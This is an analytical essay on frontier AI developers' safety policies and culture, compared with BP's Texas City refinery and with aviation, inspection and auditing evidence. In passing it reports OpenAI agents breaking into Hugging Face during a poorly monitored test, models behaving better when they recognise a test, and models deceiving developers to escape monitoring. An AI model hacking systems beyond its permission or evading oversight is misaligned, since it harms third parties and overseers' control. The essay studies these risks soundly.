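Barkett and colleagues expect a drifting industry's rules to make more allowance for competitors over time, and this has happened. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy included a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind made its adoption of safeguards partly dependent on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its own provision that April. In February 2026, Anthropic made the idea central to its policy.

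GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

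Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and the science of testing could not settle whether they had passed them. For example, the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic added that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the old policy's safeguards alone. One security standard, for instance, would probably require help from national security agencies.

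Anthropic's argument about rivals is a reason to keep developing frontier AI only for as long as the company remains more careful than they are. Suppose two developers each supply half of the world's most powerful AI. The chance of a catastrophe would be 2% if everyone used the careful developer's models and 6% if everyone used the careless one's. With each supplying half, the overall chance is 4%. If the careful developer stops and its rival takes over its customers, the chance rises to 6%. It also rises to 6% if the careful developer continues but lowers its safeguards to match its rival's. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a pause by one developer would give its rival time to slow down too.

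Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can show that it has contained the risk. In the first case, the promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The policy is close to a written version of the pressure claim, since Anthropic commits to the most caution when it is furthest ahead. The company can also pause in other situations, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

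OpenAI's April 2025 framework left even more to the company's discretion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) examines which actions the framework required, encouraged, discouraged or merely allowed. The framework called for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of the risks in a large public catalogue. It also allowed the chief executive to release a system with dangerous capabilities. This analysis shows what a company could do without breaking its own rules, but its actual conduct can be stricter than the rules require or, as in Wells Fargo's branches, much worse.

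### Close to a threshold

The real test of a safety policy comes when a model approaches one of its thresholds, and both companies were revising their policies at about that time. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra and was slowing work on the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Whatever the old framework failed to guarantee, it evidently had some influence, because OpenAI was applying one of its thresholds when it slowed the model.

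Developers may not discover that a threshold's definition is ambiguous until they get close to it and have to use it. That is also when they have the strongest motive to weaken the rule, because it is about to work against their interests. It is therefore hard to tell whether Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of what it had learned or because the rule had become inconvenient. On February 10, Anthropic noted that it could not confidently rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research without relying on more subjective judgments than it would like. It responded by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy required only if the model had crossed the threshold. Two days later it announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors, and on February 24 it dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not.

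The threshold for AI research has since become the most important one. Anthropic considers it met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI to progress at twice the normal rate, at least partly because AI is doing the research. If computing power and the efficiency of its use each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be 9-fold. At twice the normal rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

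METR, an outside reviewer, disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company's models were to its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but might plausibly have crossed that threshold already. METR had extensive access to private data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

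Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. A drifting company would be more likely to keep finding reasons why it had not reached the threshold. However, Anthropic was nine days from selling shares to the public, and hiding such a judgment then would have been legally dangerous. Admitting it also had fewer consequences than before, because the company was no longer committed to pausing at the threshold regardless of what its rivals did.

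### Staff who spoke and staff who did not

The best-known resignation over safety culture is still that of Jan Leike, who helped lead an OpenAI team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI was growing quickly and could raise money easily when Leike left. If he was right, its new resources did not reach the people responsible for making its future models safe, which weakens the resources claim. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he may have had an interest in criticizing OpenAI, but his complaints were specific and concerned a team he had helped run.

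OpenAI seems to have had commercial priorities before it had commercial success. In 2017, Page Hedley, its policy and ethics adviser, presented executives with ideas for avoiding an AI arms race. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Hedley's later account to The New Yorker, in which Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise money and win. OpenAI had no product with large sales at the time, so if Hedley's recollection is accurate, revenue cannot have created this attitude, though it may have helped preserve it.

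Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, called for a pause in AI development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Alexander estimates that Coxon gave up millions of dollars in shares, so he had no obvious financial motive to exaggerate. His departure shows that a well-informed employee thought the risk unacceptable, but it is little evidence of how Anthropic's managers treat a bad test result. He objected mainly to building such systems at all under present conditions, and would presumably still object if a company investigated every warning promptly.

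Other staff share some of these worries. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) summarizes a November 24 Axios article based on conversations with more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios found that researchers and executives were divided over how fast to develop AI, and that some staff wanted to pause training. The staff were most worried about unreleased models that the companies use internally, which are usually more capable than public ones. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better during it than it would otherwise. Others interviewed believed that people could keep control even if the models became much more capable.

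Growth may have changed Anthropic's culture. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but it now employs more than 5,000 people. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people who said the company has at times struggled to keep its original habits. Suppose 80% of a company's first 500 employees joined because of safety, but only 30% of the next 4,500 did. The share who joined for that reason would fall from 80% to 35% without anyone changing their mind. Success would then weaken safety culture through hiring rather than by making existing managers complacent, and careful recruitment could counteract it. Five people are too few to establish that this has happened at Anthropic, and a company spokesperson told Nolan that it remained true to its original vision.

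Most of the people who could confirm or contradict the insiders' accounts have not spoken publicly. Employees who think their company handles warnings well have little reason to call a reporter. Some of those who disagree may keep quiet to protect their jobs, their shares or their friendships. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Others in his position may have signed. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to prevent people from raising safety concerns. Axios' interviews covered only two companies, so the lack of accounts from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is no evidence that their staff are content. There are also almost no accounts from contractors, who build some of the tests.

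Growth also affects how many people speak out. If 1% of employees quit over safety each year and a tenth of them do so publicly, a company of 1,000 will have one public resignation a year and a company of 5,000 will have five. Commentators could easily mistake the increase for a decline in safety culture. Rising share prices have a less predictable effect. Employees waiting to receive valuable shares have more to lose by leaving, but those who already own shares they can sell can afford to resign. Resignations may therefore rise after a stock market listing for reasons unrelated to safety.

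Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI were using their executives' warnings about AI to win public favor and influence the rules for their industry while they prepared to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracted from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Alexander replies that independent experts are just as worried, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before either company existed. This convincingly answers the charge that the executives invented their fears for profit, but executives who sincerely fear a catastrophe could still approve rushed tests.

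### What the ratings grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that might threaten humanity.

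SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risks. Its July 2025 ratings gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The two organizations agree about the top two and about xAI but disagree about whether Google DeepMind or Meta is better, which suggests how much a rating depends on which criteria the rater chooses and how it weights them.

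Both organizations rely largely on what companies publish or choose to disclose, so they measure policy much better than culture. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating after the October 2024 revision because the company had replaced some precise thresholds with more general descriptions. That revision could have lowered the rating even if Anthropic treated warnings the same way as before. Graders can read a rule that lets safety staff stop a launch, but they cannot easily find out whether anyone has used it or what happened to that person's career afterward.

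The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C+ seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test the company was not properly monitoring. One incident can't prove a rating wrong, since a well-run company can also have an accident. But the fault lay in how OpenAI passed on and responded to internal alerts, a problem that published documents would hardly have revealed.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a safety team even exists. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

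The Future of Life Institute's grades are only weak evidence of how commercial success relates to safety. Meta is one of the most profitable companies in the world and xAI has easily raised billions of dollars, yet both got poor grades, so money alone evidently doesn't produce a good safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI earn the most from AI models and have the best grades, which is the opposite of what we would expect if commercial success simply shielded weak safety culture. With only five companies, though, differences in their founders could easily explain the pattern.

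### Slowing down without an accident

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

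This delay is probably the best evidence against the claim that commercial success lets weak safety culture persist. Anthropic had just completed a record stock market listing, and it accepted the delay without a public disaster forcing it to. The decision was not simply a reaction to that month's criticism. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company had already announced in October that it planned a policy on the pace of development. Judged by what came before it, the delay also looks like learning, because Anthropic had concluded three weeks earlier that it had met its threshold for AI research.

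It is less clear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Releasing a product late might lose the company a lot of sales. But smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, so Anthropic can use the time to prepare a better training run. If the delay barely slows its research, it is a smaller sacrifice than it appears, and weaker evidence of how much weight Anthropic gives to safety.

Amodei explains such decisions by a "Race to the Top". He argues that if a leading company adopts a responsible practice and prospers, its rivals will copy it to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in it. His argument is a version of the market-discipline claim that relies mainly on employees. It has some support,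 since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and some developers have since added filters against biological weapons.

But rivals can copy loose rules as easily as strict ones, as the spread of provisions about competitors suggests. Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy, because leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But the argument from influence could justify almost any release, because every commercial success makes the company more influential. A manager who believes that the company's growth is good for safety has a sincere reason to put growth first.

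Anthropic has also replaced some binding commitments with public goals, which it grades itself. The original safety policies were supposed to make developers work urgently on safeguards, as one of the people who devised them recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company that could not launch a model without a safeguard had a strong reason to finish it. A public goal with a date sets an aspiration level for safety, but its effect is milder because the company can miss the goal and launch anyway. So far, Anthropic has met some of its goals early. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. It finished in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

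OpenAI made a proposal of its own on the day Amodei announced the delay. Its leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company left the exact threshold open, and that it argued that a developer holding back alone could lose ground to competitors. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

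exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicted text better would have a lower one. Perplexity alone could miss important progress, because a developer might make a model better at acting on its own without making it much better at predicting text.

A company gives up almost nothing by making a proposal that its rivals haven't accepted, so a proposal is much weaker evidence of safety culture than a delay. OpenAI can also cite its August pause, which it describes as a competitive sacrifice, but the pause came after the break-in. Neither company has yet had to keep to a voluntary limit while losing customers to a competitor that ignored the limit.

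## Which warnings and outside pressures have corrected firms in other industries

AI developers have had little time to test their voluntary limits, but older industries have decades of evidence about what makes firms correct weaknesses. Managers may fail to act because they track a measure that cannot show the danger, or because they lose little by ignoring a clear warning. BP, the British oil company, had both problems at its refinery in Texas City, Texas.

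### A good injury record at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. The liquid was normally six and a half feet deep. By early afternoon it had reached 158 feet, while a faulty instrument showed less than nine feet and falling. Liquid then shot out of a stack connected to the tower, and an idling truck ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

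In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the head of BP's refining business that their injury rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion there, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety in early 2005 might be the best ever too, and that the refinery had made over $1 billion in 2004, more than any other BP refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) quotes both statements.

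The injury rate was the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. It left out deaths, so it could improve in 2004 even though three workers died that year. It also mostly reflected what the industry calls personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. These are frequent and usually hurt one person. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, which seldom hurt anyone but can kill many people at once. Personal safety measures, such as persuading workers to wear seat belts, don't prevent these problems.

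Process safety at BP's Texas City refinery worsened between 2002 and 2004, as leaks and similar releases rose from 399 to 607 a year. BP recorded these releases but did not reward managers for reducing them. Half of the refinery's bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety, and the injury rate was the only safety measure that counted in 2003 and 2004. BP removed the completion of process safety tasks from the bonus formula in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible linked the fall to the change in the formula.

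After the explosion, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of a major accident. BP's reporting system made the mistake harder to notice because it combined figures from different refineries before they reached the head of the refining business, who therefore couldn't see a bad result at a single refinery.

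But senior executives had other warnings. A 2002 internal study, which BP shared with executives in London, described more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years and serious concern about a major accident. A BP vice president later told investigators that the leadership had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that a good result can weaken the response to a warning about something else, although the good result here was a safety statistic rather than profit.

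The refinery was very profitable, but BP said it earned too little for the capital it used. In late 2004, near the end of a record year, BP asked the refinery to cut its budget by 25%. The refinery's head objected and won back less than half of the cut. This fits the pressure claim better than the shielding claim. It is also a problem for the resources claim, since the refinery was earning plenty of money and still running equipment that its managers knew was faulty.

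The investigators disagreed about how much to blame budget cuts. The Chemical Safety Board said years of cost-cutting had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. The Baker panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. But BP had paid for the panel, and the panel's charter barred it from assigning blame, so the lack of a conclusion does little to clear the company.

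### Surveys of safety climate

Workers at Texas City knew of dangers that the injury rate did not reflect. In late 2004, the consulting firm Telos surveyed 1,080 of them and interviewed 112 people. In January 2005 it reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", especially among those who worked closest to the equipment. They thought managers gave seat belts too much attention compared with explosions.

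Such a survey measures what psychologists call safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much priority their managers give to safety. Safety climate is easier to measure than safety culture because a questionnaire can capture it. If low scores reliably came before accidents, regulators would have a warning before anyone got hurt.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that workplaces with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries. A work group's shared climate was more closely related to accidents than personal traits were. But in many studies of this kind, researchers ask people about safety climate and past accidents at the same time. A worker who saw a colleague get burned last month will probably give managers a low score, even if the managers have since improved.

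*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted later injuries. Climate did have some predictive value, particularly workers' opinion of how committed their managers were to safety, but it predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period.

The Telos survey could have had the same defect, because it followed three deaths and a $30 million fire. Its details were more valuable than the general level of fear it recorded. Workers and contractors described a shortage of money for inspections and hazards they would not expect at neighboring plants. Managers could have checked these complaints whatever had prompted them. They accepted the findings, but the explosion came two months later, and several instruments they knew to be faulty were still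 unrepaired on the day of the restart.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Near misses should have been another warning. In the five years before the explosion, operators had let the liquid rise above the instrument's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. They did not report it, and managers did not look at the computer records. Eight earlier releases had come from the same stack system, and three never entered any BP database. Since none of these events had ended in an explosion, it was easy to see them as normal operation rather than near misses.

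Workers also had a reason to keep quiet. The refinery's 2005 safety plan warned that staff were not reporting every incident, "in fear of consequences". In 2004, managers had introduced a policy called "Just Culture", under which they were supposed to punish deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. At the same time, the refinery's head increased the use of punishment to create what he called a culture of discipline. People who have just seen a colleague punished may not trust managers to recognize an honest mistake.

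American aviation had to solve this problem after a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington in December 1974 and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA first tried to collect reports of such events itself, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 it arranged for NASA, which had no power to punish them, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details, then remove anything that could identify the person and add the account to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can correct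 it. In return, the FAA will generally not fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation that they reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The system has collected well over a million reports, so people evidently trust it. Nobody has shown by experiment how many accidents it prevents. American airliners have become far safer since 1976, but engines, navigation and training have all improved too. The number of reports, like airlines' incident counts, is a poor measure of how often a hazard occurs. The system is mainly useful for revealing hazards that nobody has thought to count.

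### Random inspections and public shaming

Warnings only help if managers have a reason to act on them, and before the explosion the government gave BP very little reason to. Ten workers died at the Texas City refinery over twenty years, and in that time the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collected $77,860 in fines from it. At its 2004 rate of profit, the refinery earned that much in about 40 minutes. OSHA made only one planned inspection of process safety there, in 1998. It focused on workplaces with high injury rates, so it relied on much the same misleading measure as BP. Nationally, it made about one planned process safety inspection a year for every 500 hazardous facilities it had targeted.

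It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether more inspections would help, because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, and these would probably improve somewhat anyway. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which made it possible to avoid this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

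Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. These figures imply that the average injury cost about 19% less, so inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular, although a few very expensive claims can distort such an average. Levine and his colleagues found no harm to sales, credit ratings, jobs or the firms' survival. This makes it less plausible that unsafe firms in Oregon survived longer because safety was too expensive for their competitors.

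The California study is strong evidence that an inspection can make an ordinary workplace safer. It does not show that an inspection would have prevented the Texas City explosion, because its main outcome was the kind of injury that BP had already been reducing. The businesses were also small compared with BP. They were single-plant firms, according to Harvard's 2012 summary of the study, and their owners may take an inspector more seriously than a multinational's managers do.

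Inspectors can reach only a few workplaces each year, but publicity can spread the effect of one inspection much further. In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers about employers with serious violations, generally when the proposed penalty was at least $40,000 (Johnson, 2022). An employer facing a penalty of $41,000 has probably behaved much like one facing $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened around employers just above and just below the threshold to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violations.

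After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one facility, other facilities complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Talking Biz News puts the improvement in compliance at 73%. Duke University's *One Press Release OSHA Violations Yields Compliance Equal 210 Inspections* adds that nearby facilities improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. OSHA still needs inspectors, because it can publicize only the violations they find. Later press releases in the same town might also have less effect than the first.

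Employers seem to have acted mainly because they feared how their workers would respond. This gives some support to the claim that markets discipline firms, provided someone outside the firm first reveals the danger. The American Economic Association warns that weaker unions and struggling newspapers could make press releases less effective. Johnson told the association that workers now publicize bad practices on social media, which might partly make up for the decline of local newspapers.

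### Who pays the auditor

Many industries rely on private auditors instead of government inspectors. The audited firm usually hires and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where high-polluting plants had to submit an audit every year.

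Existing safeguards barred auditors from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban those who submitted false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was usually less than it would cost to take and analyze the samples properly. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings. Independent engineers measured pollution at the same plants and found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible.

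The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without notice.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accuracy.

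To measure accuracy, they calculated for each pollutant

d = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the engineers' readings, or how much they typically varied. They then averaged d across pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment was still 45,000 rupees, so the bonus for accuracy did not add to the cost.

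Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had changed the rules. So the improvement came largely from changing who paid the auditors and whether anyone checked their work, rather than from attracting more honest people.

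The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. They had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. More truthful audits might have achieved little if the regulator had been unwilling to punish anyone.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They think the parts depended on one another. A higher fee without checks would let auditors pocket the extra money. If plants could still choose their auditors, checks alone might not outweigh the business an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. The experiment suggests that rotating auditors and threatening to ban them, as many industries do, may not be enough.

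### Whether correction lasts

Firms that improve under pressure may slip back when it ends. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examined every recall by carmakers selling passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Carmakers had fewer government-mandated recalls in later years if they had learned from voluntary recalls than if they had learned from mandated ones. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this partly to shallower learning, because a company acting under orders does what the regulator asks without looking for the deeper cause.

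Another possible explanation is that a carmaker that gets used to announcing its own recalls will leave the regulator fewer to order, even if it makes just as many defective cars. Its greater willingness to admit faults would still be a real improvement in safety culture, and it would get dangerous cars off the road sooner. Companies that recall cars voluntarily may also have been more conscientious to begin with. So the study is a reason to doubt that a single order will change a company's habits, but it does not show that regulators should wait for companies to act voluntarily.

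Even a strong reaction can fade. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that serious errors push firms toward safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. They followed 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004. After a serious problem with a drug, a company ran larger clinical trials and published more about the results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*

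A company's focus on safety after a failure helps to bring about its own end. While the company concentrates on safety, it neglects new products and costs, which eventually seem more urgent. Journalists move on to other subjects. Early success in preventing another failure also gives managers a false sense of security. Cyert and March's theory would predict this cycle, since safety no longer seems to be the goal in trouble. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) suggests that such cycles occur in all industries, but evidence from drug companies alone can't establish that.

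BP's later history is consistent with the company having forgotten the lessons of the Texas City explosion, or never having fully learned them. OSHA fined BP more than $21 million after the explosion, the agency's largest penalty at that time. In 2009 OSHA proposed another $87 million in fines, mainly because BP had not completed repairs at Texas City that it had agreed to make. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Executives from BP and the rig's owner were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day of work. The Baker panel had recommended an independent monitor for at least five years, but only for BP's refineries.

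Failure may teach more than success. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit. It found that an organization's chance of a failed launch fell more with experience of failures than with experience of successes, and that what it learned from failures faded more slowly. This agrees with the idea that a long run of successes gives managers little reason to look for faults.

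However, the statistics in such studies can mislead. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the rocket study among several that try to predict the next result from running totals of past successes and failures. Suppose many organizations each launch two rockets, every launch has a 50% chance of failing, and nobody learns anything. From the first launch to the second, the failure rate falls from 100% to 50% among organizations that failed the first time and rises from 0% to 50% among those that succeeded. A researcher who compared each organization only with itself would wrongly conclude that failure had taught the first group and success had made the second careless. Chance could therefore explain part of the apparent advantage of failure, though it less easily explains why the lessons of failure would last longer.

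### What the effective measures share

The clearest common feature is financial independence from the firm being examined. The Gujarat experiment supports this, though it tested independence only in combination with checks and better pay. The aviation reporting system similarly keeps confessions from both the employer and the regulator, but the evidence for that system is mainly that people are willing to use it.

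Good evidence also supports the use of publicity. Johnson measured its effect on other employers, which is useful for deterring a whole industry, but a company already in the headlines may react differently. Publicity can also discourage confidential reporting. If every near miss led to a press release naming the person who reported it, few people would report one. Aviation avoids this conflict by publishing what happened without naming the people involved.

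The case for repeated inspections is partly an inference. Drug companies paid less attention to safety as pressure eased, which suggests that pressure has to continue, but none of these studies compared a single inspection with a series of them. Safety officials disagree widely about how often inspections are needed. When the Chemical Safety Board investigated Texas City, Contra Costa County in California was inspecting each hazardous plant every three years and Britain every five. At OSHA's rate, a typical plant would have waited about 500 years for a planned process safety inspection.

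Pressure also probably works best when it imposes a cost that large earnings cannot absorb. This is mostly an inference, supported by cases such as the limits on Wells Fargo's assets and Boeing's production. Higher profits can weaken the effect of a fine even when managers are not complacent. Suppose a firm could correct a fault by delaying a product for a week, at a cost of $10 million in profit. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance of a $30 million fine, so the expected fine is $15 million and the delay is worthwhile. If the firm's profits triple, the delay costs $30 million, but the expected fine is still $15 million. A manager who considers only these amounts will now leave the fault alone. A fine that rose with profits, or a limit on growth, would preserve the incentive to correct it.

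Few of these studies tested whether pressure works less well on richer firms. The Gujarat experiment included only plants with less than about $2 million of capital investment, and the California study left out firms with several plants. The study of metal mines comes closer to testing this. Violations rose with the price of the metal even though inspectors visited the mines routinely. Inspection therefore did not cancel the effect of higher prices, though violations might have risen more without it.

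Two studies of recalls considered reputation, a form of success distinct from wealth. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage had a weaker effect on voluntary recalls at manufacturers whose products the media rated highly. Their reputation seems to have protected them from pressure, which fits the shielding claim. But Rhee found that carmakers with middling reputations for quality were the worst at reducing defects, while those with either strong or weak reputations did better. A company with an excellent reputation may find it easier to ignore critical coverage but still have more reason than an average company to prevent defects.

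## Outside pressures on AI developers

California has required AI developers to report serious accidents since January 2026. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers also face lawsuits, federal investigators, new shareholders and critics on their own staff. So far, few of these pressures have done them much harm or clearly changed what they do.

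### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety policy, follow it, and justify any major change within 30 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally.

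California's law gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer must report it only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law therefore excludes most near misses, which American aviation has collected reports of since 1976. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now calls this gap a mistake.

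New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but its definition of an incident is similar to California's, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California's reports are also exempt. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it prevents the kind of publicity through which OSHA's press releases improved safety at American workplaces. California will publish anonymous yearly totals from 2027, but there are so few frontier developers that the state will have to leave out most of the detail or let readers guess which company it is describing.

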